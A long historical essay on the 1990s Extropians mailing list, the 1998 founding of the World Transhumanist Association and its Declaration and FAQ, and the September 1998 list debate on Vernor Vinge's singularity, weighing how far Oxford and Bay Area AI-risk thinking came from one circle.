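# The 1990s transhumanist mailing lists and the origins of Oxford and Bay Area thinking about AI risk

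## The Extropians list: what it was, who wrote on it and what survives

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present human limits of lifespan, mind and body. In the 1990s transhumanists were few and scattered, and they met mainly on an email list that the Extropy Institute, a small organisation in Los Angeles, ran from 1991. Subscribers wrote about life extension, space colonies, free markets and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of molecules). Some also wrote about machines more intelligent than any human, and what such machines might do to humanity.

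Two of those subscribers later founded institutes to work on that question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000; it later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. The economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Bostrom's institute, also wrote on the list. This overlap raises the question of how far Oxford and Bay Area thinking about AI risk was the work of one circle. The answer depends largely on what the list was, who wrote on it, and how much of it can still be read.

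### From a magazine to a mailing list

The list grew out of a magazine that began with the enthusiasms of Max More. More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s, according to McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*. As a student he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor for cryonic suspension, the freezing of a body after death in the hope that later medicine can revive it. He then moved to Los Angeles to write a doctorate on personal identity, and there he met Tom Bell, whose adopted name was Tom Morrow.

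In 1988 the two published the first issue of *Extropy*. *The Subculture* gives the print run as fifty copies, though this history circulates online as a repost and so deserves some caution. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the Extropy Institute to 1990 and its email list to 1991. More later told the newsletter Roots of Progress that two graduate students with no money had started the Institute, and that this was not the best way to start an organisation. In 1995 the Institute's office was still an upstairs room in his apartment.

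Extropianism was More's own form of transhumanism, optimistic and, at first, strongly libertarian. The name plays on entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. *The Extropian Principles*, in the version More posted to the list in July 1996 (More, 1996), defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, though nobody ever gave it a unit. It defined extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase extropy, and set out five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last principle was the political one. A spontaneous order arises without a planner, as prices do in a market, and More looked forward to a society that would leave behind democracy, feudalism and authoritarianism for a network of autonomous agents who coordinate by trade.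 The next version (More, 1998) described extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanist thinking, which implied that there could be others.

In the Principles, More asked for "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that would transform life for the better, and he scorned people who predicted disasters, especially environmentalists. He used the word "Singularity" once, as some extropians' name for a time when change will be so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it, and he did not describe it as a threat. Anyone who wanted to argue on the list that a new machine might end the human race therefore had to disagree with the founding document.

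### How the list worked

A subscriber to an email list of the period sent a message to a single address, and a program on a server copied it to every other subscriber without an editor reviewing it. Subscribers answered by quoting the earlier message and typing their reply beneath each passage, so messages in a long argument repeated much of what had come before. The list's manager explained the mechanics in a welcome file, which David McFadzean (1996) reposted in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* after a subscriber had lost his copy. Replies went to the whole list by default, and a subscriber who wanted to answer one person privately had to type in that person's address. McFadzean asked people to quote only a couple of lines and not to send "me-too" messages.

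This default is useful to historians because disagreements on the list were public unless someone took the trouble to make them private.

The welcome file also lists eleven groups of subjects, including cryonics, nanotechnology, rational ethics and art. Artificial intelligence shares a group with artificial life. In August 2000 alone, the list carried threads on genetically modified rice, gun law, copyright, the Root Beer Challenge and the strength of materials. Arguments about superhuman machines were only part of the discussion, and probably not the main part for most subscribers.

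The list's rules had a libertarian flavour. The list administrator judged disputes under what McFadzean's file describes as a private legal code, and an adjudicator heard appeals. The list was not a place for debating "the basics", and anyone who defended socialised medicine, or a natural death at sixty, could expect to be "refuted, and finally ignored". Agreement on fundamentals was therefore close to a condition of taking part, which matters for any claim about how like-minded the subscribers were.

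The Institute kept changing the list's rules. *META: Extropians list to become two lists* (More, 1998) announced that the existing list would open to anyone, including anti-extropians, and would allow discussion of the basics, while a second list, Extropians-Select, would take only paying members. In August 1998 *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, by Greg Burch (1998), a director of the Institute, set out a formal complaints procedure. Complainants had to certify that they had first tried to settle the matter off-list, and the loser could appeal to a panel of ordinary members. By November 2000 newcomers who were not members had to give their true name and a telephone number, though More (2000), in *Re: Extropians Mailing List*, stressed that they could still post under a pseudonym.

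Later that month More also had to rule on subject matter, after a run of posts on mysticism and astrology. Yudkowsky wanted a stricter line. In *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list*, More (2000) agreed with him about astrology but called his general view "overly narrow" and said the list also welcomed artistic and social perspectives on the future. Yudkowsky had already tried running his own forum. *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999), his announcement of April 1999, described a separate list for people who were trying to bring the singularity about. He was considering sending the Extropians a weekly summary of its discussions with the names removed.

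### Boom, silence and revival

Traffic on the Extropians list rose, collapsed and rose again. Tim May was one of its most frequent posters and a leading figure on the Cypherpunks list, where programmers discussed cryptography and privacy. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, May (1996) recalled that the Extropians list carried more messages a day than Cypherpunks for most of 1993. Subscribers complained of noise, and the managers tried ratings for posters and then quotas on how much each person could post. May thought these measures did more harm than the noise. He and another prominent poster, Perry Metzger, had left by early 1994.

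The list's own automatic statistics support his account. In June 1994 a subscriber forwarded one weekly report to Cypherpunks, and Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, remarked that the list had gone quiet since May left. The report lists 24 messages from 21 people, none of whom wrote more than twice. By January 1996, two years after leaving, May had heard that traffic was below one message a day. His information was second-hand, but it is consistent with the 1994 figures. McClellan describes a livelier list in March 1995, with devoted members uploading "vast transhumanist tracts on a nightly basis". He had come to write about a cult, and nightly tracts are hard to reconcile with the roughly three messages a day in the 1994 report. His figures for membership and readership are more useful. He counts about 360 paid-up members of the Institute and another 500 people reading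 the list.

Burch remembered that the list had once been a private service for members and paying subscribers, most of whom already knew each other off-list. He recalled that it opened up, dropping the fee and changing its software, a little over three years before he wrote, which would be 1995. According to messages from the time, the decisive change came in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server under McFadzean and its posts began to appear on the web. Either the list opened in two steps or Burch was a year off, and the messages are the better evidence.

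After the opening, the list became much busier. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), which announces a new tool for searching the archive, counts about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, which works out to about 45 messages a day. In August 2000 there were 1,633.

### Where the main figures were

In about 1998 the people who matter most to the later story lived in different places. Bostrom was a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics. Hanson worked on health policy at the University of California, Berkeley. He was already known among extropians. Three years earlier McClellan had put him first among the magazine's thinkers, for his plan to let people bet on scientific questions and his essays on what would follow if human minds could be copied into computers. Sandberg was a student in Sweden and active in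 a transhumanist association there.

Yudkowsky was about nineteen and had no university position. Where he lived has to be inferred. The headers of his June 1999 message in *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky 1999) and his Singularitarians announcement that April both show a clock five hours behind Greenwich. That was the time in Chicago in those months, while California was seven hours behind. A clock setting is weak evidence of where he lived, but it is good evidence that he wasn't writing from the Bay Area.

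So there was no Oxford group. More's Oxford degree is a coincidence, since he had left for California more than a decade before Bostrom arrived at the university, and Bostrom came only after his doctorate. The title page of version 2.1 of the *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom 2003) gives Bostrom's affiliation as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

Some extropians did live in the Bay Area. McClellan met one who shared a house in Sunnyvale with two others so that they could make each other more productive. The Extropy Institute's *New Mission Statement and Information*, of November 1997, promised full members invitations to social events in Los Angeles and the Bay Area. More also travelled north to the region for meetings of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology. But in 1998 the Bay Area had no organisation whose subject was the danger of superhuman machines.

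### The membership roll

Accounts of the list usually name its famous members. Wikipedia, as quoted in the 2026 announcement, names eleven: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Hal Finney, Wei Dai, Nick Szabo, Eric Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil, Julian Assange and Todd Huffman. A 2023 forum post, *a double feature on the extropians*, gives a similar set and calls them prominent members of an online group. Neither version gives a date or cites a message for any of them.

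Messages from five of the eleven survive. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom all wrote on the list in the later 1990s. Finney, a programmer, was so well established on the list that the 1996 welcome file closes with his long statement on what extropianism is. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists posts there by Dai, a cryptographer and programmer, from 1997 to 2003.

Szabo and Drexler had real connections with the movement, but less direct ones than the people who argued on the list week after week. Szabo, a computer scientist who wrote on digital money, contributed four articles to the magazine, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, an online catalogue of its contents. Among the main contributors it names, only J. Storrs Hall wrote more, with six. Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, was widely read by extropians and gave some forecasts to an extropian survey in 1995.

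The connection is even weaker for Minsky, a founder of AI research, and Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew the milieu, puts both among the well-known names "behind the movement", together with Drexler and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine. Goertzel does not say that they posted to the list. People named as inspirations seem to have later been listed as members. The roll is the only evidence for Assange and Huffman.

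These men may still have subscribed, since people could read without posting and the list was private until 1996. But the roll suggests a list full of celebrities, and the surviving threads show a different mix of people. Hanson gathered fifteen posts by eight people from a discussion in September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The eight include Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge, but also Damien Sullivan, Damien Broderick, Michael Lorrey and Mitchell Porter, none of whom the roll mentions. The roll also omits Sandberg, who belongs in the history of AI risk more than most of the famous people it names.

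### What survives

The public archive begins in late July 1996, though 1998 is sometimes wrongly given. That August, a subscriber asked whether a complete archive existed. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, replied that there was none for the first five years. Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained why there probably never would be. On the private list, subscribers had needed the author's permission to forward a message to anyone else. Anyone publishing the old messages would need permission from "a ton of people" or face blame from them, so he considered anything of value in them "essentially lost".

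The old messages were lost, at least to the public. Three weeks later, in *Extropians list archives*, More (1996) mentioned that he had almost all of them and would be delighted if somebody went through them and wrote to the people who had posted them. Nobody seems to have done it, because the same question came up again in 1999. That June, Yudkowsky, who had thought the list started in 1996, learned that five earlier years were missing and replied largely in capital letters, comparing the loss to that of the library of Alexandria. In *Re: Nextropians*, More (1999) told Yudkowsky to relax, saying that he himself had practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and that at least a couple of others had it too.

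In his outburst, Yudkowsky took 1996 for the founding year, so he had not been part of the private list. Any friendships that formed there, among people who already knew each other, formed without him.

The magazine, *Extropy*, is better preserved. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* reports that all seventeen issues survive as scans, although some are not yet searchable. The magazine is the fuller source for the years before 1996, but More edited it, so it contains only what he wanted in print and none of the quarrels.

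Messages from July 1996 onward survive in several copies, including a raw dump and an index that Wei Dai hosts. The 2026 tool, which its maker wrote with the help of the AI model Claude, makes them much easier to use. It shows whole threads, gathers each author's messages, tags messages by keyword, links dead web addresses to archived copies, and maps messages so that those with similar wording lie close together. The first version covered only the original list. A veteran subscriber then pointed out that, after technical trouble, the list had restarted on a new platform as extropy-chat, with many of the same people. With that list added, the collection holds 256,000 messages over twenty years, with a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. Because the tags rest on keywords and a program grouped the messages into topics, a cluster of posts about AI can help a reader find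 relevant messages but is little evidence of what anyone believed. The dates are not always reliable either, because they come from the senders' own computers, and one message in the folder for August 2000 is dated 2036.

Even a complete archive would hold only what people chose to say in front of several hundred others. The list's rules sent personal disputes to private email. Members also had Extropians-Select from 1998, and Yudkowsky's allies had their own list from 1999. People met in person too. The Extropy Institute's *Support our future* records conferences in 1994, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001, and a weekend at one of these could strengthen a friendship more than a year of threads. Public messages can show that two people argued, when, and in what words, but a lack of messages between them is only weak evidence that they weren't close.

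### Three readings and three tests

There are three distinct accounts of the list's role in later thinking about AI risk. In the first, one connected group produced both Oxford and Bay Area thinking on the subject from the 1990s on, and the two institutes were branches of that group. In the second, both grew out of one 1990s community but then became separate traditions, with different methods and different friends. In the third, the lists played a much smaller role, bringing together people whose ideas and careers took shape elsewhere, in universities, in books or in private study.

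Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote on the same list, but that is consistent with all three possibilities. Three tests provide the stronger evidence needed to distinguish between these possibilities.

One question is whether the ties lasted. Sharing a thread is hardly a tie, since anyone who posted for a few years on a list of this size would share threads with most of the other regulars. Joint work, shared funding, jobs and continuing correspondence count for more, particularly after people had left the list. If the two sides formed a single network, these stronger ties should continue without a long break. If the list was a common milieu, they should thin out as each side finds its own colleagues. If it was a meeting point, there should be few of them, or they should date from later and have formed some other way.

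Another question is whether the people agreed. The list turned away defenders of natural death, so agreement about life extension or the value of technology proves little. The agreement that matters is about whether superhuman intelligence would arrive suddenly, whether it would be good for human beings, and what anyone should do about it in advance. Disagreement on these points does not refute the single-network reading outright, since friends can disagree, but it makes it hard to speak of one school of thought.

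The hardest test to apply is dependence, or whether the later institutes needed the list for people, money or ideas. In September 1999, for example, Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked subscribers who had founded the Extropy and Foresight Institutes, who their early funders were, how they had found volunteers and what their charters said. He added that people could guess why he wanted to know, but should not take it as a promise. The next morning Sandberg (1999), in *Re: History of ExI and Foresight?*, directed him to the records of the Swedish transhumanist association, which had also begun as a mailing list. This exchange shows dependence of a sort, for advice and example, but not for funding. More's complaint about the Extropy Institute's poverty suggests that the Extropians had little money to give. In the same interview he said that the organisations on which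 Silicon Valley later spent millions had grown "out of our movement", but he has an interest in that claim because it gives him credit for founding organisations he did not run.

Ideas are harder to trace than money. The 1996 welcome file told newcomers to read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast of machines that succeed humanity, before asking questions. If two subscribers used the same phrase about intelligent machines, one may have got it from the other, or both may have got it from a book they had been told to read. Showing that an idea came from the list requires dated messages in which one person proposes it and another, who had thought otherwise, adopts it.

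## The founding of the World Transhumanist Association in 1998

On 2 February 1998, Bostrom told the Extropians list that talks about a World Transhumanist Association (WTA) had gone far enough for him to ask for volunteers (Bostrom 1998, *Announcement*). He was then a doctoral student in London and founded the WTA with the British philosopher David Pearce. Because Bostrom later ran the Oxford institute, the WTA is early evidence of how much his work there could have owed to the Extropians.

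In the announcement, Bostrom wrote that the WTA's aim was "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". He promised that it would publish a journal, hold conferences, help journalists, and tell the public about the risks of the new technologies as well as their benefits. Membership would be free, and he needed people to look after web pages, design a logo and set up mailing lists. He didn't mention extropianism.

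The first response from More's side was friendly. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and More's wife, congratulated Bostrom and praised a picture on the new website that she thought would make a good logo. Bostrom replied that Sandberg had made the picture and that he had put it on the site, though others he had shown it to were less keen.

On 27 February 1998, Bostrom opened a separate list for "associates", members who were willing to do some of the work (Bostrom, 1998, *WTA mailing list*). He asked them to propose tasks, offer skills and take responsibility for jobs. A year later, in *WTA Update 3* (Bostrom, 1999), he wrote that a central mailing list was great for theoretical discussion but not an effective way of getting things done, and he put his hopes in local groups instead.

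By then the WTA's membership had grown quickly, from 120 on 29 May 1998 to 275 by 10 October and 466 by 20 February 1999. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Extropy Institute's roughly 360 paid-up members in 1995, because joining the WTA was free and took only a web form. Bostrom remarked on the "huge untapped potential" of members who said they were eager to help if only they knew how, which suggests that many of them were not yet doing anything.

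The active local groups were European. A Dutch group, Transcedo, organised the first conference, TransVision98, where people discussed what Europe could contribute to transhumanism. Sandberg's Swedish association, Aleph, organised the next one in Stockholm, and *WTA Update (27 February 2001)* (Bostrom, 2001) reports that a German group was preparing the fourth, in Berlin. Bostrom did not treat the Californian Extropy Institute as a rival. In February 1999 he advertised its next conference to his members and thought it might be the biggest transhumanist gathering so far.

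Progress towards an academic discipline was slower. *WTA Update 2* (Bostrom, 1998), which Pearce also signed, reported that the *Journal of Transhumanism* had published its second paper, by Hanson, and that Finney had joined its editorial board. Bostrom was also co-editing an anthology of transhumanist texts that he hoped to place with a major university press. The two founders suggested that academics among the members could help by saying the word "transhumanism" often enough in the coffee room. They wanted the idea to become "utterly mainstream".

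### The Transhumanist Declaration

The WTA needed a statement of belief, and its members wrote one on the associates' list in about two months. In *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998), posted on 27 March, Bostrom asked the Extropians to comment on the latest version and named thirteen people who had already done so, among them More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Pearce. On 8 April, in *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998), he announced the new title and a version that would "have to do for now".

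The March draft has seven points. The drafters began by predicting that technology will radically change humanity, and called for serious effort to understand what is coming. They argued that people who are generally open to new technology have a better chance of turning it to advantage than people who try to ban it, and they claimed a moral right for anyone who wishes to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities. Max More could have written all of this. But in the fifth point, the drafters wrote that it would be tragic if unnecessary prohibitions kept the benefits from arriving, and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct "because of some disaster or war involving advanced technologies".

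More deliberately kept negative statements out of his own Principles. When somebody proposed in 1996 that he add a sentence against racism, More answered that the Principles were a condensed statement of what extropians were for, and that he had been keeping more and more closely to this positive focus. A warning about extinction would have fitted no better. The sixth point of the Declaration is also in some tension with More's liking for social orders that nobody plans. It calls for forums where people can debate what needs to be done, and for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented", which seems to assume that somebody will be making decisions on behalf of others.

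Still, the Declaration's March draft mentions artificial minds only once, in a list of things whose limitations technology might remove. The extinction clause is broad enough to cover them but does not name them. *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998), which survives in a version lightly revised in 2001, lists extreme possibilities ahead, from superintelligent machines to the reanimation of frozen patients. In the entry on "Extinction of intelligent life", Bostrom wrote that the risks are as enormous as the potential benefits, but his example is a terrorist group with nanotechnology. The entry on superintelligent machines contains no warning. In a 2001 postscript, he wrote that his focus had since moved towards obstacles and downsides, and that planning to minimise the risks of destructive technology was now a central concern.

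The last point of the March draft was the most political. It committed transhumanists to scientific humanism and stated that, although most of them believed in individual freedom, transhumanism in itself was "politically neutral". Within three days, one subscriber objected that fundamentalism, conservatism and strong restrictions on personal or technological development could not support any kind of transhumanism, and that a transhumanist should oppose or flee most political regimes. Lee Daniel Crocker replied that he was himself a religious fundamentalist, his religion being "atheist/libertarian/rationalist". In the 2002 wording, the last point still ended by stating that transhumanism supported no particular party, politician or political platform.

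Humanity+, as the WTA is now called, credits the original text to twenty-two authors. The term is loose, since Bostrom had thanked about half of them in March for comments, and More may only have commented on a draft. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky is listed.

### Pearce and the well-being of all sentience

Pearce came from outside the Extropians list. He studied philosophy at Brasenose College, Oxford, according to a biographical entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. In 1995 he wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He was a utilitarian, so he judged actions by the happiness and suffering they produce, and he counted the suffering of animals as well as people.

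In a 2017 interview with Timeship Buddha, Pearce recalled that Mitchell Porter, who also wrote on the Extropians list, contacted him early in 1996 to say that his manifesto was a form of transhumanism. The label put him off because he associated it with free-market fundamentalism, the extropians and the American West Coast, not with "utilitarian ethics and a welfare state for bunny rabbits". In 1997 Bostrom sent him some astute questions about the manifesto and overcame his doubts. Pearce was recalling these events twenty years later, but his account is consistent with one detail from the time. When Bostrom announced the WTA, he signed with a personal web address on hedweb.com, the domain Pearce used for his email.

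Pearce also said that the Declaration, which he dated to 1998, included a commitment to the well-being of all sentience. The March draft has no such commitment. The 2002 wording does, covering artificial intellects, humans, posthumans and non-human animals, so the commitment must have been added in the last days of drafting or in a later revision. It took transhumanism well beyond More's Principles by adding concern for other sentient beings to a creed about what individuals may do with their own bodies and minds. The 2002 text also mentioned artificial minds a second time, again as something to benefit.

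### Why there had to be a second organisation

Bostrom wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that he and Pearce founded the WTA as a general basis for transhumanist groups "across the political spectrum". They also wanted a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in some earlier gatherings.

The messages of 1998 support this, but the reasons appear in them one at a time. Academic respectability appears in the first announcement, political neutrality in the March draft, and an explicit worry about cults in July, five months after the founding. In *The image of transhumanism* (Sandberg, 1998), Sandberg told the Extropians that they had an image problem. The list had been discussing fortified island nations, escape into space and how to survive the Y2K problem (feared computer failures at the turn of the millennium).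 To outsiders, he wrote, these discussions sounded like gun-toting survivalism, and talk of the Singularity might as well be talk of the Rapture. Whether the impression was fair didn't matter: "they make us look like a cult". He wanted membership of Aleph and the Extropy Institute to be "something that looks good on my CV". He proposed offering people one modest idea at a time, such as wearable computers, and letting them work out the rest.

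McClellan had written about the Extropians in much those terms in the *Observer* three years earlier, so Sandberg had reason for concern. Kathryn Aegis, a writer who became one of the WTA's most active volunteers, was less worried. She told Sandberg that it was too early to worry about the image of a movement hardly anyone had heard of, and that acceptance would come as transhumanists moved into teaching, publishing and research. Hanson thought that a respectable Extropy Institute was too much to hope for, but that it might be possible to create "sub-associations" one could be proud of. He also wanted an academic-quality journal. He had the latest article in the *Journal of Transhumanism* and complained that it badly needed open peer review.

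Hanson made the most direct argument in these exchanges for a second body. A mailing list that was open to anyone and had a libertarian reputation could not easily become a learned society, but an association with a neutral charter and a journal might. His doubts about the journal were also fair, since it had published very little so far.

### Writing the FAQ, and the objections to it

Bostrom responded to Sandberg's complaint a day later in *Let's do an FAQ!* (Bostrom, 1998), asking subscribers to send him the five objections they heard most often from outsiders so that he could count them and then work out good answers. A week later, in *Let's work on the FAQ!* (Bostrom, 1998), he had 28 questions, which he planned to put up for discussion in four batches of seven. He did not use the WTA's own working list for this, and told the associates to join the Extropians list or the general transhumanist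 list if they wanted to take part.

Burch, the Extropy Institute director, said that the Institute already had a FAQ. Bostrom expected to use a lot of it, but said that a general document would have to be somewhat different and that the extropians might want to change the answers on politics and economics for their own version. Burch later drafted several answers himself. In one, he described the WTA as an "umbrella organization" that sought academic acceptance for transhumanism and the Extropy Institute as the oldest of the groups, so he evidently saw a division of labour between them.

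In October Hanson and Bostrom brought a private conversation about the definition of transhumanism onto the list. Hanson proposed defining it only as a forecast that technology would probably change the world so much in a century or two that our descendants would no longer be "human" in many ways. Max More disliked "descendants", because nearly all the transhumanists he knew thought they had a reasonable chance of changing that way themselves. His own proposal, in *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion*, described a movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally altering the human condition". The definition in the 2003 edition of the FAQ borrows this wording almost exactly, with "improving" in place of "altering".

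In that edition Bostrom also wrote that transhumanism includes the study of the technologies' "potential dangers" and that even the survival of the species could be at risk. Separate questions cover whether the technologies could cause human extinction, whether governments should ban them, and whether superintelligent machines would threaten ordinary humans. He had revised the text since 1999, so the first version may not have contained these passages.

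Bostrom presented that first version on 20 February 1999. In *The FAQ is completed!* (Bostrom, 1999), he wrote that it had more than 15,000 words and at least fifty contributors, and he especially thanked Aegis and Sandberg. He asked transhumanists not to evade good objections with clever rhetoric, but to accept opponents' valid points and be grateful for them.

Within two hours, Vita-More congratulated him and raised two complaints. As a member of the Extropy Institute's advisory council who was not a libertarian, she did not want the FAQ to tie extropians to libertarian politics. She also thought it inaccurate to credit the definition of transhumanism to many people, "especially" Aegis and More, because More had created the world view.

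Bostrom at first defended the text. He pointed out that the disputed sentence only noted that extropians aligned with libertarians on many issues, and he offered to replace it with a line from the Extropians' own FAQ, which called them "close kin to the libertarians". On credit, he replied that Julian Huxley had coined the word and that "no one person defined or originated transhumanism". More wrote that night that he had been the first to use the word in its current sense, to define it formally and to write an essay on it, in 1990, and he called the FAQ "unjust" for leaving this out. He added that if nobody was going to pay him for the work, he at least wanted the credit. Less than five hours later Bostrom, answering Vita-More, offered a sentence stating that More had written the first definition of the word in its modern sense. Almost the same sentence appears in Bostrom's 2005 history,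 where he also named More among the main contributors to the FAQ.

More did not object to the WTA's political breadth. In the same message he disagreed with another subscriber, Tim Bates, who wanted transhumanism to rule out every communitarian form of government. More wrote that transhumanism was a genus and extropianism one species of it, and that he saw no reason why there could not be socialist transhumanists, or even racist ones. More (1998) had already told the list in December that an Extropian need not be a libertarian either, which dismayed a subscriber who had thought libertarianism was the only difference between Extropians and other transhumanists.

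### What the WTA took from the Extropians

The Extropians were changing in the same direction. While drafting version 3.0 of his Principles in September 1998, More wanted a "more sober" style and considered dropping the term "Self-Ownership" because ownership was a political idea. The finished version included "open society", which Bostrom later described as More's replacement for "spontaneous order". These changes came after the WTA's founding and Sandberg's complaint, but More did not give either as his reason.

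The political contrast between the two bodies continued after these changes. In January 2002 the sociologist James Hughes posted the abstract of *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) to the Extropians list. He called transhumanists' usual politics a militant libertarianism, typical of affluent American internet culture, and said some in the WTA were building a "liberal democratic" alternative. He had corrected some factual errors after comments from More and Vita-More. Hughes was himself arguing for a democratic transhumanism, so he had a reason to draw the contrast sharply.

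The WTA relied heavily on the list for people and text. Sandberg wrote some of the FAQ answers, Burch drafted others, Hanson gave the journal a paper, Finney joined its board, and More supplied much of the definition. Bostrom himself came up with the plan to make transhumanism an academic subject, which reflects where he was working. Pearce's ethics also came from outside the list.

Yudkowsky is nearly absent from the record of the founding. The Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the FAQ credits him, but its credits cover close to a hundred people and several editions, so they don't show that he helped in 1999. The Lifeboat page also dates the WTA's adoption of the FAQ to 2001, although Bostrom was already presenting it as the WTA's in February 1999. In his 2005 history, Bostrom grouped Yudkowsky with Drexler and himself as transhumanists for whom reducing existential risks (those that would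 destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential) had been a central preoccupation. That grouping belongs to a later date, and the messages about the founding show Bostrom working with Sandberg, Hanson and More.

The dispute over credit did no lasting damage to relations between the two organisations. In 2011, Pearce told the Swedish Manniska Plus Magazine that More and Vita-More were both on the WTA's board.

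## The September 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity

In the summer when Bostrom was gathering questions for the transhumanist FAQ, Hanson was organising a debate on the Extropians list about superhuman machines and how fast they would change the world. The idea behind it went back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought people would probably build the first such machine in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under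 control.

In an essay for a NASA symposium in 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer in San Diego, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He popularized the word "singularity" for what would follow. He wrote that the superhuman mind might be a computer, a person with a very good computer interface, a network that "wakes up", or a biologically improved human being.

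Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be fast. Animals adapt through natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. People can test possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster than brains would bring a similar speedup, and they could build still more intelligent successors in even less time. Vinge wrote that everything might change within a month or two, or a day or two. He also called the singularity an "opaque wall across the future", beyond which things are "completely unknowable". He took the word "singularity" from physics, where it means a place at which a smooth, simple model stops working, and he later said he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

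### Thirteen essays and an open list

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity jumped between topics too quickly to make progress, so he tried to keep everyone to Vinge's version of it. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the list on 17 August that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's writings. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) names all the invitees, including Good, Drexler, Minsky and Moravec. Those four did not send comments, but thirteen people did, among them Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson.

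Vinge answered each of them in writing, and from 6 to 19 September anyone on the list could join in. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, passed on a warning that Vinge's teaching might make his replies slow or brief. Hanson told subscribers that he would be both editor and participant and would make clear in each post "which hat I'm wearing" (Hanson (1998), in *Singularity discussion has begun*).

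His selection of fifteen messages is a convenient introduction to the debate, but he took part in it himself, and the selection omits Bostrom's main argument and Yudkowsky's long reply to More. The list archive contains a fuller case for a sudden change.

### Insects, goldfish and the opaque wall

Vinge noted in his replies that the essayists most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He had compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly. Humans, he argued, have a general language and several sciences of mind, and groups of people can manage systems too complex for any one of them. He expected "a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than the wall Vinge described.

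Bostrom objected on more practical grounds. He wrote that if the world after the singularity were unknowable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it happen in a desirable way, because nobody could tell what effect their present actions would have. Any later work on making superhuman machines safe depends on those effects being at least partly predictable. Sandberg had already complained that people used the singularity to end inquiry, the way religious believers use the will of God.

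On the list, Finney took seriously Vinge's analogy that posthumans are to us as we are to insects, but argued that it proved much less than people thought. Insects understand nothing, including human beings, so the fair question is whether their built-in model of the world works when they meet us. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sound policy because some people try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long lived off human beings without any grasp of human society. In the same way, people might predict the features of posthuman behaviour that are simple enough for human concepts, while missing nearly everything else.

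Vinge kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but admitted he had no "killer argument" for it. He defended a milder claim, that progress after the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. This mostly satisfied Hanson, who moved on to the question of speed.

### Why should growth jump?

In his opening argument on 7 September, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) began by suggesting that most people would agree that if our descendants survive for another billion years and keep improving their technology, they may well create superhuman minds and a world we can hardly imagine. Vinge expected the same within a few decades, with most of the change happening in a few years. They therefore disagreed only about timing, and Vinge had offered little support for his timing except the analogy with evolution.

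Hanson reduced the analogy to the proposition that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He compared this with two periods of history, and neither fits it well. Over the previous hundred thousand years, except roughly the last century, progress had sped up enormously while the human brain ran at the same speed. During that last century, computer processors had become vastly faster, but the rate of progress had barely changed.

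Finney suggested that computing power might have to pass a threshold before it mattered. He proposed comparing Earth's total computing power with its total brainpower. Computers were still a tiny part of the sum, but if they kept improving, they would make up most of it within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow thousands or millions of times over.

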